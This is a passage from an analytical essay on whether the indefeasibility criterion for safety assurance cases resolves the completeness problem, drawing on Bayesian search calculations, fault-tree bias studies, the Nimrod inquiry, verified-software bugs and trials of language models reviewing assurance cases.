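It works less well when a team deliberately simplifies an argument and makes it deductive again. Bloomfield and Rushby expect people to lower their confidence in some of the remaining claims, since these now have to support more. But if 15 claims remain, an average drop from 0.99 to 0.987 would bring the result back to 0.82. Few people can make such fine distinctions. On one scale Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for experts' judgements, "very confident" stands for 0.99 and the next level down, "confident", for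 0.9.

The answer does not help when nobody has thought of the missing hazards. Suppose two teams analyse the same system. One finds all 20 hazards, and the other finds 15 and believes there are no more. Each adds a side-claim that its list is complete, so both arguments are deductive. If both teams are 99 per cent confident in their side-claims, the first gets a result of 0.81 and the second gets 0.85. The second team's result would be lower than the first's only if its confidence in the side-claim were below about 94 per cent. But it has no reason to be less confident than the first team, because it doesn't know about the five hazards it missed.

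## Does the criterion only restate the completeness problem?

The team that found only 15 of the 20 hazards could sincerely report that its case meets the indefeasibility criterion, because it has dealt with every hazard on its list, has evidence that the list is complete, and cannot think of anything that would change its decision. Applying the criterion would not help it discover its mistake. Rushby raises this objection himself when he asks, "how can we know that we have thought of all the 'unknown unknowns'?"

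Written out as an argument, the charge is that the criterion is circular:

1. A case meets the criterion only if no credible doubt remains that could change the decision, and this includes doubts that nobody has considered.
2. To verify that a case meets the criterion, people must therefore know that no unconsidered doubt would change the decision.
3. They know this only if they know that their search for defeaters has missed none that matters.
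4. The difficulty of knowing that is the completeness problem, which is the reason they wanted a stopping criterion.
5. So people who follow the criterion may stop once they have solved the completeness problem, but they are no closer to solving it.

The criterion is open to the same complaint as the advice to sell a stock when its price peaks. The advice is correct, but anyone who could recognize the peak would not need to be told to sell then.

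### Which readings are circular?

On the factual reading, indefeasibility means that no truth exists that would change the decision, so the criterion does only restate the completeness problem. Verification is even harder than the argument suggests, because people would also have to know that there are no misleading truths, such as a false alarm in a test log that nobody has read.

Step 1 is false of the imagination reading, which covers only information that people can think of, so they can check it without knowing what they have missed. Step 1 is also false of the recorded-doubts reading, which covers only the doubts in the file. But the team with 15 hazards would pass on either reading. Both readings avoid circularity by leaving out the doubts that nobody has considered, which are the ones that make it hard to know when to stop.

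On the confidence reading, step 1 is true but step 2 demands too much. People don't need to know that no unconsidered doubt matters, only to have good reason to be confident of it. The fire warden who has walked through every room has such a reason. The confidence reading avoids the charge of circularity if a search for defeaters can also provide one, but not if the team's confidence is only a feeling.

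### Looking only for doubts that matter

One reply is that the criterion requires people to find only the credible doubts that could change the decision, not every doubt. This is a real restriction, but its two conditions, credibility and the potential to change the decision, work differently.

People can use the words "could change the decision" to guide a search for doubts before they have thought of any particular one. The makers of the protection system can work backwards from the accident they fear. If the plant overheats and does not shut down, then the control logic never received a correct reading, or it received one and did not order a shutdown, or it ordered a shutdown that did not happen. This list is complete whatever the makers know about the plant. Rushby similarly pictures a whole assurance case as a space of concerns that the subclaims divide.

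But a complete division doesn't show what is in each part. "The logic never received a correct reading" covers every cause of wrong readings, including those nobody has thought of, and the makers usually have to identify a cause before they can prevent it.

Engineers can sometimes guard against an effect instead of each of its possible causes. Rushby describes a monitor for an aircraft's fuel system. It checks whether the fuel is balanced from side to side, whether it keeps the centre of gravity in the right place, and whether the engine tanks hold enough. It warns whenever one of these conditions fails, whether the cause is a leak, a broken pump or something new. Engineers then have fewer causes to foresee, but they still have to consider what happens after the warning. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447. The autopilot detected the problem and handed control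 to the pilots. The pilot flying misread the situation and kept the aircraft stalled until it hit the ocean, killing everyone on board.

People can judge whether a doubt is credible only after someone has thought of it, so the word "credible" shortens the list of doubts but does not narrow the search for them. This raises a more serious difficulty for the reply, because the people who decide which doubts are credible are often the same people whose imagination is in question. If nobody on the team has worked at a plant where the temperature can rise suddenly, they are unlikely to think of testing for sudden rises, and also unlikely to take the idea seriously if a visitor suggests it. The restriction, which Rushby intended to exclude pointless objections, would then exclude an important one.

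The obvious remedy is to let other people judge. In *Must Assurance be Indefeasible?*, Rushby gives his opinion that cases written from scratch for a single system are likely to be unreliable, because too few people have challenged them. He would rather rewrite existing standards as assurance cases, or build new cases from accepted patterns, so that many more people would have considered which doubts are credible. But anything they all missed will be missing from every case built on the same pattern.

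### An ideal to aim at

Rushby's answer is that the criterion is valuable because it is so demanding. It "raises the bar" and forces people to argue that they have thought of everything. In his slides he asks whether engineers dare to give it up, since it creates "the obligation to try to think of everything". On this view, the criterion is worth aiming at even though nobody can test whether they have met it.

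In a footnote he compares it with the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's definition of truth as the opinion towards which endless investigation would lead. A later writer paraphrased this as whatever is "indefeasible", meaning that no amount of further inquiry would defeat it. Scientists can aim at truth in this sense, and do better work because of it, even though they can never certify that they have reached it.

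This is a good defence of the criterion as a standard. But Bloomfield and Rushby also use it as their stopping condition, and an ideal that takes endless investigation to reach cannot determine when engineers have tried hard enough to think of everything.

### Finding out later

The criterion has content because a team can be wrong when it says its case meets it. If the protection system later misses a sudden rise in temperature, there was a fact that would have changed the decision, so the case never met the criterion on the factual reading.

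Such discoveries may come too late. Rushby mentions the nuclear accident at Fukushima as a failure of the assurance process, in which people had assessed the hazards inappropriately. In aviation, being wrong does less harm at first, because a new type of aircraft enters service in small numbers. The regulator initially needs confidence only in a few aircraft for perhaps six months. If these fly without failures, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. When problems appear, as they did with the Boeing 787's batteries in January 2013, the regulator can ground the fleet. A reactor's protection system offers less opportunity to learn this way, because it may go years without having to act.

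On the confidence reading, a single discovery proves much less. If a team is 92 per cent confident that it has missed nothing important, it should be wrong in about 8 of every 100 comparable cases. One mistake does not show that its confidence was unjustified, but 30 in 100 would. Rushby suggests that 90 per cent confidence that a system has no faults similarly means that, of ten systems that passed the same evaluation, at most one would ever suffer a critical failure. He admits that nobody can demonstrate this conclusively. So a team's confidence can also be mistaken, but only a long record of similar cases would show it, and a company that builds one protection system every few years will not collect such a record by itself.

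### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science have met the completeness problem in another form. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford pointed out that scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, and that this works only if the true theory is among those they considered. He argued from history that it often was not. For example, nineteenth-century biologists studying heredity failed to think of explanations that fitted their evidence and that later biologists accepted. Stanford called this the problem of unconceived alternatives, and thought today's scientists probably face it too when they theorise about things they cannot directly observe.

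An assurance team that eliminates doubts reasons in the same way, and accident reports give it similar grounds for modesty. But engineers can choose to build something about which there is less to overlook, while scientists have to take nature as it is. For example, as an airliner climbs from warm, dense air into thin, cold air, the rules for moving its control surfaces have to change. A single adaptive program could make the adjustments, but regulators consider such programs too unpredictable, so manufacturers use as many as 30 separate sets of rules and have each one certified. Rushby notes that adaptive control played a part in the crash of one of NASA's X-15 spaceplanes. It caused trouble only in combination with failures in other parts, and such combinations are easy to overlook.

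Other philosophers have defended the opposite inference, that a failure to find alternatives is evidence that there are few to find. They developed this no-alternatives argument for physical theories that nobody can yet test directly, such as string theory. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) explains that a satisfactory rival to a theory may not exist if scientists have searched long and exhaustively without finding one. It also calls unconceived alternatives the argument's "obvious vulnerability". According to *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2015) used Bayesian probability theory to prove that the failure to find alternatives can confirm a theory.

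With defeaters in place of rival theories, this becomes a reply to the charge of circularity. A team can have evidence that it has missed nothing important without knowing what it might have missed. The evidence is that it looked and found nothing more. For this to count, several conditions have to hold:

- People must have been open, before the search, to the possibility that no important defeater remained. Someone who was certain that there was one will learn nothing from a failure to find it.
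- The search must have had a real chance of finding an important defeater if there was one. Otherwise it would have found nothing in either case.
- People need separate grounds for trusting the searchers, because there is a rival explanation for the result. Perhaps they simply were not "diligent or clever enough", as *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* puts it.

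The second condition is most worrying for complicated systems. They tend to have more defeaters, and their complexity makes each one harder to find. A search that finds none is therefore weaker evidence for these systems than for simpler ones, even though they need that evidence more.

The track record of earlier searches can help with the third condition. Defenders of the no-alternatives argument combine it with a "meta-inductive" argument from the success of similar theories. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) explains that if a new theory resembles several earlier ones, scientists can use what they learned about how many rivals those theories had as a starting estimate for the new one. Rushby similarly advises that the assurance of highly critical systems should build on methods that have already succeeded, such as those in the DO-178C guidelines, rather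 than on novel arguments.

Critics accept a weaker form of the argument. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that cautious scientists rarely claim a theory has no alternatives, and more often call it the best available. An engineering team could likewise claim its design has fewer known defeaters than any other it has considered. This would help a company choose between designs, but a regulator also has to decide whether the best design is good enough.

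### How much an empty search is worth

A calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the search. Let h be the probability, before the search, that a case has an important defeater, and let s be the probability that the search would find it if it existed. If the search finds nothing, then:

> P(important defeater | nothing found) = h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)]

Suppose h is 0.3 and s is 0.8. Of 100 such cases, 30 have an important defeater, and the search finds it in 24 of them. The search finds nothing in the other 76 cases, 6 of which have a defeater that it missed. So when the search finds nothing, the probability of an important defeater falls from 0.3 to 6/76, or about 0.08. If s is 0.2, the search finds the defeater in 6 of the 30 cases and misses it in 24. It finds nothing in 94 cases, and the probability falls only to 24/94, or about 0.26. The two files could look the same,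 since both would show a completed search and no open doubts.

A second search with a detection probability of 0.8, if it is independent of the first, would reduce the probability from 0.08 to about 0.02. If the second team has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the probability will stay at 0.08. Most pairs of teams are probably somewhere in between. If the second team would find 30 per cent of the defeaters that the first had missed, the probability would fall to about 0.06. The second team's overall success rate can therefore be misleading, because the reduction depends on how well it finds the defeaters that the first team missed. Independent searches can make up for poor detection, but it would take about seven at 0.2 to achieve as much as one at 0.8.

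The team can do this calculation without knowing what the missed defeater is. If it has good grounds for its values of h and s, it has good grounds for its confidence, and the charge of circularity fails against the confidence reading. Rushby's account of aircraft certification already relies on a judgement of this kind. It uses a model by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, which starts from the probability that software has no faults and does not require a list of possible faults. If this probability is 0.9, the software has at least a 90 per cent chance of completing any number of flights without failing, because software without faults cannot fail.

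An empty list is also weaker evidence when the searchers judge credibility badly. Suppose the team notices 80 per cent of important defeaters but wrongly dismisses a quarter of those as not credible. Its effective detection probability falls to 0.6, and the probability that an important defeater remains despite an empty list is 0.15, almost twice as high as before.

An assessor who doubts the team's ability will draw a different conclusion from the same empty search. Suppose she thinks s is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. When the search finds nothing, she should lower her probability that there is an important defeater from 0.3 to about 0.18, and raise her probability that the search was poor from 0.50 to 0.55. If her initial probability of an important defeater had been 0.9, she would lower it only to 0.82, and raise her probability that the search was poor to 0.75. A result that reassures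 the developers may therefore convince a sceptical regulator only that they did not look properly. The rival explanation in the no-alternatives argument works in the same way.

Even a reliable figure would not settle how much confidence is enough. In the earlier example, deploying the protection system made sense if the probability that it was unsafe was below 0.01, and the team estimated 0.002. Suppose there is also a 0.08 chance of an overlooked defeater. If such a defeater would raise the probability that the system is unsafe to 0.05, the overall probability is about 0.006 and the team can still deploy. If it would raise it to 0.5, the overall probability is about 0.04 and the team should not deploy. In that case, even two independent searches at 0.8 would leave the overall probability slightly above 0.01. How confident the team needs to be depends on how serious the overlooked defeater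 might be, which is hard to estimate when nobody has thought of it.

The starting value h is another weak point. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.3, a search with a detection probability of 0.8 would leave a probability of 0.23 rather than 0.08. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports considerable doubt among practitioners that anyone can obtain reliable absolute probabilities for confidence in a safety case. The calculation is more trustworthy for comparing searches. A team that doesn't know whether the remaining probability is 0.08 or 0.23 can still see that a second search by people with different experience would help more than another week with the same people.

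### Can anyone measure the search?

The charge of circularity has become a question about how good the search for defeaters was, which can be studied. In his lectures, Rushby accepted that teams might search with more or less rigour depending on the risk, but added, "I do not see how to attach a measure to this." He recommended that they justify indefeasibility "as rigorously as feasible". But what is feasible depends on a team's time and money, so this advice partly brings back the budget as the reason to stop.

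The probability s is an obvious candidate for such a measure. One way to estimate it is to insert known flaws into a case and count how many the searchers find. Another is to compare two teams that have worked separately. Suppose each finds 20 defeaters, and 16 of these are the same. The second team has found 16 of the first team's 20, or 80 per cent, which suggests that it finds about 80 per cent of all defeaters. Its own 20 would then be 80 per cent of the total, so there are about 25. Together the teams have found 24, which leaves about one. (Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of the marked ones they catch again.)

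This estimate will be too low if the teams have the same blind spots, because a defeater that neither team could have found does not affect the overlap. It also treats all defeaters as equally easy to find, although the important ones may be harder. Still, it provides some evidence about what both teams have missed, and Rushby's remark is therefore too pessimistic if he meant that no measure is possible. It is fair if he meant that nobody had a measure that engineers could rely on. (How often people actually find planted or overlooked flaws is an empirical matter, and the next section examines the evidence.)

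A team could present such evidence in a separate document. In 2020, Rushby suggested supporting confidence in an assurance case with a second case based largely on past experience with the same or similar methods. In May 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues called the process by which evaluators review and assess an assurance case a "metacase", or "case about the case". They announced a report on it and another on systematic methods of searching for defeaters. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby still described a paper on the metacase as "in preparation", and it does not appear to have been published since. They published a report in December 2025, but it is about how to calculate confidence in an argument. Bloomfield's 2026 proposal for a document that justifies people's understanding of a system has a similar purpose, but it concerns understanding in general rather than the search for defeaters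 specifically.

The writer of a metacase must decide what evaluators should see. Bloomfield and colleagues report disagreement about whether defeaters should play any part in evaluation. Their colleague Shankar holds that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide the defeaters for those who want evaluators to review the finished argument on its own. Hiding them may help evaluators form an independent view of the system. But evaluators cannot judge how good the search for defeaters was without seeing which doubts the developers found, which they dismissed and why.

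A metacase does more than move the completeness problem up a level, because it can be useful even if it omits a reason to distrust the search. Suppose the metacase gives a detection probability of 0.8, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong and the true figure is 0.2. After an empty search, the probability of an important defeater is then 0.10, compared with 0.08 if the metacase were certainly right. This works only if the metacase's figures come from somewhere other than the developers' opinion of themselves, since a team with a blind spot about the system will probably have the same blind spot about its own search.

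### What other stopping rules claim to know

Other stopping rules avoid circularity mostly by claiming less. Suppose the protection system's team found 24 doubts in the first week, 12 in the second, 6 in the third and 3 in the fourth. It has eliminated 43 of these 45 and spent its budget.

The count of eliminated doubts, 43|45 in the notation of Goodenough and colleagues, covers only the doubts that the team has identified.

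The falling rate of discovery provides information about doubts that the team has not found. The number found has halved every week, and if this continues, the team will find about three more doubts however long it searches (1.5 in the next week, 0.75 the week after, and so on). This estimate assumes that the undiscovered doubts resemble those already found and that the team is still searching as hard as it did at the start. The rate would also fall if the team were tired or had run out of ideas. Doubts that the team's method could never uncover would not affect the rate, so the team might find ten more in a day after bringing in an engineer from another plant.

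A team that stops when its budget runs out needs to know only how much it has spent. Setting that budget by the value-of-information rule, however, would require the same probabilities that are hard to obtain here.

On the confidence reading, the indefeasibility criterion requires more than any of these rules, because people must have good reason to think they have not overlooked a doubt that would change the decision. The falling rate can be part of that reason, especially if a second team with different experience sees the same decline. But the makers cannot tell from a forecast of three more doubts whether one of them is the sudden rise in temperature that their system would miss.

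## How well can people and tools judge that no important doubt remains?

On the confidence reading, a team has to judge how likely it is that its list of doubts is missing an important one. The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this kind of judgement in *Fault Trees*. They showed people a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. Some people saw a version with several main branches removed. Everyone was asked how many failures came from causes that were not on the diagram.

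### The car that would not start

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe the study's design in *Facts vs. Fears*. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Ninety-three college students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Each student had to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and divide the 100 among the branches they saw. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

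Students with the full tree assigned 7.8 of the 100 failures to "other" and 39.0 to starting, ignition and mischief together. Students who could not see those three branches should therefore have assigned the sum, 46.8, to "other", but they assigned 14.0 on average. The experimenters repeated the test with professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen of them saw the full tree, and 16 saw the tree without those three branches.

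| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | Correct "other" with the pruned tree | "Other" that people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, but their figures show a larger difference than that suggests. With the same three branches missing, the students moved 16 per cent of the missing failures to "other" and the mechanics moved 41 per cent. The groups were small, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people with more knowledge of the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Experience helps, but the mechanics' estimate was still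 only half of what it should have been.

People attributed most of the failures from the removed branches to the branches they could still see. Students who saw the first pruned tree blamed the battery for 43 failures in 100, compared with 26 among those who saw the full tree. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. If the same happens with assurance cases, leaving out a hazard makes the system look safer to readers.

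The "correct" values are estimates from other people who saw the whole tree, not repair statistics, so the experiment shows that people's estimates depend on the diagram but doesn't show what stops cars from starting. It also measured a single estimate. Nobody asked the students to search for missing branches, whereas an assurance team may spend months looking for missing hazards. We can therefore infer little from the result about how many hazards a good search would find, but it is a reason not to rely on a reader's impression that a list looks complete.

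Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may not think of causes they cannot see (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs and put it under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity sometimes made the problem worse. Ambiguity is fairly harmless here, since a cause filed under the wrong branch is still on the list. Availability is more serious because it affects what people can imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study of flood plains in which Kates described people's inability to "conceptualize floods that have never occurred".

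If availability is the main cause, a second team should write its own list of doubts before it sees the developers' list. The team that writes a countercase could do this before reading the original case.

### How often are very confident people right?

A team may know that its list could be incomplete and still be too confident in it. In another experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, 66 people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 per cent of the time, but should have been right about 99 per cent of the time. At odds of a million to 1, they were right 90 per cent of the time. A second group first heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and probabilities. When they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more, they were right 83 per cent of the time, but should have been right at least 98 per cent of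 the time.

These were lay people answering questions outside their work. There is less evidence about experts, but it points the same way. In 1976, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment would have to be before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of including the true height, and none of the seven ranges included it. If their errors had been independent, this would happen to well-calibrated engineers only once in 128 attempts. But all seven were predicting the behaviour of the same clay, and one unusual feature of it could have misled them all. (Assessors who review the same safety case have the same problem.)

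Errors of this size would greatly change the results of calculations in Assurance 2.0. In the earlier example, 20 independent claims at 0.99 gave a result of 0.82. If claims that experts rate at 0.99 are true nine times in ten, the result should be 0.12. Nobody can tell which figure is more accurate without checking how often such claims have turned out to be true.

### Nimrod: a hazard that was on the list

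On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most probably during air-to-air refuelling, and a hot pipe in the lower fuselage had ignited it. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful one would have prevented the accident.

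According to the review's executive summary, republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with some in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and did not disclose how many hazards were still open. The Ministry of Defence's project team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, also signed it off, although its representatives had not read any of the reports.

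This sign-off failed the criterion even on the recorded-doubts reading. H73 was already in the file, and software that lists unresolved defeaters would have shown it along with many others. In this case, a simple rule against signing off with open entries would have helped more than a sophisticated account of unknown doubts.

But such a rule might only have delayed the mistake. After the handover, the project team went through the outstanding hazards and classified H73 as "Tolerable". The hazard then had a recorded outcome, so a reviewer who checked only for open entries would have found nothing wrong with it. Haddon-Cave thought the classification was plainly mistaken. To notice the mistake, a reviewer would have had to ask why a team could tolerate a hot pipe close to a possible fuel leak in a bay without fire suppression.

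The people involved did not ask because they widely assumed that the Nimrod, which had flown for 30 years, was "safe anyway". Slovic and colleagues describe the same reasoning in poor drivers, who make trip after trip without an accident and conclude that they are skilful. There was also evidence against the Nimrod's safety. A hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a warning.

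In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that none of the air crew or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped write the safety case, and few knew it existed, although they were the people most likely to have seen fuel leaks. He recommended giving front-line staff a major role and renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that their writers would stop assuming the conclusion. A new name is a weak remedy by itself, but involving people with different experience addresses the blind spots that make a second search less useful.

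Haddon-Cave also repeated a warning by the safety researcher Tim Kelly about diagrams that contain the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and then refer the reader to the hazard log. The log may not fully support that claim. Auditors often miss this because they tend to check whether a team followed the procedure. An expert witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

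### Proofs that rested on false assumptions

The Nimrod's safety case was careless work. Formally verified software is at the other extreme, because its developers have a machine-checked proof that the program does what its specification requires. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such programs that run across networked computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. The researchers found the bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to users, and some invalidated the guarantees that the proofs were supposed to provide.

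They found no errors in the protocols that the developers had verified, which are the rules for how the system's parts cooperate. This is a success, because such errors are common in ordinary distributed software. The bugs they did find came from false assumptions that the proofs relied on, mostly where verified code met unverified code. In assurance-case terms, the argument steps were deductive but depended on side-claims that were false.

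The imagination reading does not protect against this. The developers were experts, and if asked for information that would overturn their conclusions, they might sincerely have had none to offer. An outside group that concentrated on the assumptions then found 16 problems. Nobody had asked the developers that question or declared these research prototypes indefeasible, so the study does not directly test the criterion. But it suggests that people should examine the assumptions after proving part of a system correct.

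Fonseca and colleagues also built a testing toolkit that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. That fraction, 0.81, is not a reliable estimate of the toolkit's probability of detecting a bug, because they designed it after studying these bugs and it might do worse on new ones. The 16 also include only the bugs they found.

Neither example shows how often assurance cases fail. The Nimrod's safety case received this much attention because the aircraft was lost. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases in general for similar faults, and most of the equipment they covered did not kill anyone. If 60 per cent of all safety cases had open hazards at sign-off, and those hazards had no effect on the risk of an accident, two accidents would still both involve such a case 36 per cent of the time. An inquiry can trace how one open hazard led to one fire, as Haddon-Cave's did, but measuring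 how much open hazards raise the risk also requires examining the files of systems that never failed. Fonseca and colleagues chose their programs because they were verified, not because they had failed, but three research prototypes are too few to give a rate for industrial products.

### Catalogues, language models and cards

Researchers have recently tried to make the search for defeaters more systematic. Their studies show that the new methods can produce sensible objections, but the studies were not designed to count the objections the methods miss.

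*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* classifies defeaters from six safety arguments in ten papers. The team searched for safety arguments in the literature from 2004 to 2024, kept only papers that mentioned defeaters, and added arguments they had already written for small drones. Two researchers independently sorted the defeaters and then agreed on seven categories, which include logical fallacies, problems with the operating environment and invalid evidence. The only comparison at this stage was between the two researchers' labels. Because somebody had already found and published every defeater in the sample, the catalogue cannot show which kinds people tend to overlook. The researchers acknowledge that relying on published work may reinforce familiar patterns.

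A checklist of familiar patterns can still be useful. One entry is a warning against arguing that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems, which resembles the argument that misled the Nimrod team. (The entry's label for this, the gambler's fallacy, is a little unfair, because 100 successful flights are good evidence that fewer than about 3 in 100 will fail, though not that the drone is safe.) The researchers also applied the categories to a new case, about a system that decides whether a drone may take off. A trial like this can show that the categories suggest worthwhile doubts, but showing that they leave out few would require a complete list of the defeaters in that case, which nobody has.

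In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), researchers asked four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review existing assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The review had four tasks, taken from the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, which lists them in order of difficulty. The models had to trace the links between claims and evidence, check the diagram's structure, check that its wording was complete and clear, and criticise the argument by looking for defeaters. Only the last task is a search for doubts about the system, and it needs the most knowledge of the subject, so a model can be good at finding circular references and still be poor at finding hazards.

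The researchers compared the models, and three ways of instructing them, by scoring the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, but the models sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help. The researchers concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

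Better scores on these measures would still not show that a model had found the important defeaters. A review could explain five minor faults clearly and helpfully but never mention the sudden rises in temperature that the protection system cannot handle. The models also had to rate each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). A rating of 1 is an automated report that a search found no defeaters, and it is no more reliable than that search. According to *LLMs as Judges*, earlier studies of model-generated defeaters used similar measures, such as coherence, usefulness and reasonableness. The paper also cites a critical review by Graydon and Lehman (2025), who thought more research was needed to determine whether language models can do assurance work.

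Researchers can roughly estimate a model's detection rate by asking it for defeaters in a case that human experts have already examined. If the experts found 20 and the model finds 15 of those, it has missed at least five. The comparison can't reveal defeaters that both missed. It is also less reliable if the case has been published, because the model may have read the experts' objections during training. Ten runs of the same model are not ten independent searches, because they are likely to miss many of the same defeaters.

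Gohar and colleagues propose Defeater Cards for documenting defeaters. From their literature survey, they derived 16 things a team should record, including who raised a defeater, how they found it, which version of the system it concerned, and what should prompt another look at it. They tried the cards on two case studies and left user trials to future work. They did not compare teams that used the cards with teams that did not, so nobody knows yet whether the cards help people find more defeaters.

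The cards could be more useful for measuring a search for defeaters than for carrying it out. If each card records who found a defeater and when, evaluators can see how much two groups' findings overlap and whether the rate of discovery is falling. Gohar and colleagues also want teams to keep the exchanges that led them to reject an objection. With such a record, a reviewer could have asked how H73 came to be considered tolerable.

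### Planting flaws on purpose

A test organiser could measure how well reviewers detect flaws by planting some in copies of the protection system's finished case. In one copy, she removes sudden rises in temperature from the list of demands the tests must cover. In another, she replaces the report on the test oracle with one about an older version. She then gives the altered copies, mixed with unaltered ones, to reviewers who have not seen the original.

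The unaltered copies are necessary because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every planted flaw. The organiser should also count a flaw as found only if the reviewer says what is missing or wrong. A remark like "The tests may not be representative" applies to almost any case, and language models in particular can produce any number of such remarks.

If reviewers find 7 of 10 planted flaws, the best estimate of their detection probability is 0.7, but the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 0.35 and 0.93. If they find 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 0.60 to 0.79. A team would therefore have to pool results from many cases to get a precise estimate, but results from reviewers of medical devices may not apply to reviewers of reactors.

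Planted flaws are probably easier to find than real ones. Somebody had to think of each planted flaw, so a test cannot include the flaws that nobody would think of, which are the ones at issue in the completeness problem. Planting a flaw may also leave traces. If the organiser deletes a hazard but forgets a reference to it elsewhere, a careful reader can find the flaw without knowing anything about the system. Reviewers who know they are in a test will probably also read more carefully than usual.

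Planting a flaw in one place is also much easier than spreading one across a design. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where the cables controlling the safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. A reviewer who checked the argument for each cooling system separately might have found nothing wrong.

If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, the estimate of how many real flaws remain can be far too low. Suppose reviewers find 70 per cent of the planted flaws and also report 14 real ones. If real flaws are equally easy to find, there are about 20, and the reviewers have missed 6. If the reviewers find only 40 per cent of real flaws, there are about 35, and they have missed 21. A test with planted flaws is therefore more useful for exposing poor searches than for certifying good ones. Reviewers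 who find only 2 of 10 planted flaws are unlikely to do better with real ones, but a score of 9 out of 10 may overstate how well they find real flaws.

Past mistakes make more realistic test material. If a project keeps earlier versions of its assurance case, an organiser can take the version from just before someone discovered a serious defeater and give it to reviewers who don't know about the discovery. Competent people had already missed that defeater at least once. However, the test covers only defeaters that somebody eventually found.

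The car experiment was a test of this kind, since the psychologists planted an omission and knew its size. In a similar trial on assurance arguments, researchers would remove a whole branch of hazards and ask engineers what was missing and how likely it was that something was. *LLMs as Judges* did not include this kind of test, because the models reviewed the cases as originally written.

### Do cases declared indefeasible fail less often?

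A good detection rate would still be only indirect evidence for the criterion. The direct test would compare systems whose assurance cases people had declared indefeasible with systems approved in some other way, and count how many of each later failed because of an unresolved doubt. None of the studies described above did this. Bloomfield and Rushby defend the criterion with arguments and examples rather than failure rates.

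Such a comparison would be difficult. Accidents are rare, so researchers would probably have to count serious defeaters discovered after approval instead. If 10 per cent of ordinary cases and 5 per cent of indefeasible ones had such a defeater, they would need more than 400 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to search equally hard in both groups, because a team that keeps looking after approval will find more defeaters and make its own case appear worse. Teams that choose to follow a demanding criterion are probably more careful than average anyway, so researchers would have to assign the criterion at random to separate its effect from the team's. A regulator may not allow that for a reactor.

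## Does the criterion work for AI systems and for systems that change after deployment?

The protection system suits an assurance case because it does one simple job and engineers understand the physics of the plant. Rushby writes that assurance rests on two "bedrock assumptions". People must be able to predict how the system will behave in the world and, with enough effort, gain near-complete insight into that behaviour. Where either assumption fails, a team may spend years searching for doubts and still have no good reason to think it has found the important ones.

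He thinks traditional aircraft systems meet both conditions. They deal with well-understood physics (he says that nothing is more accurately modelled than the flow of air over a wing), with simple devices such as flaps and landing gear, with other computers, and with trained pilots and controllers. The American regulator makes these systems more predictable by requiring them to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. That restricts how designers schedule tasks and use multicore processors, so the industry has gained some of this predictability by giving up designs that might have performed better.

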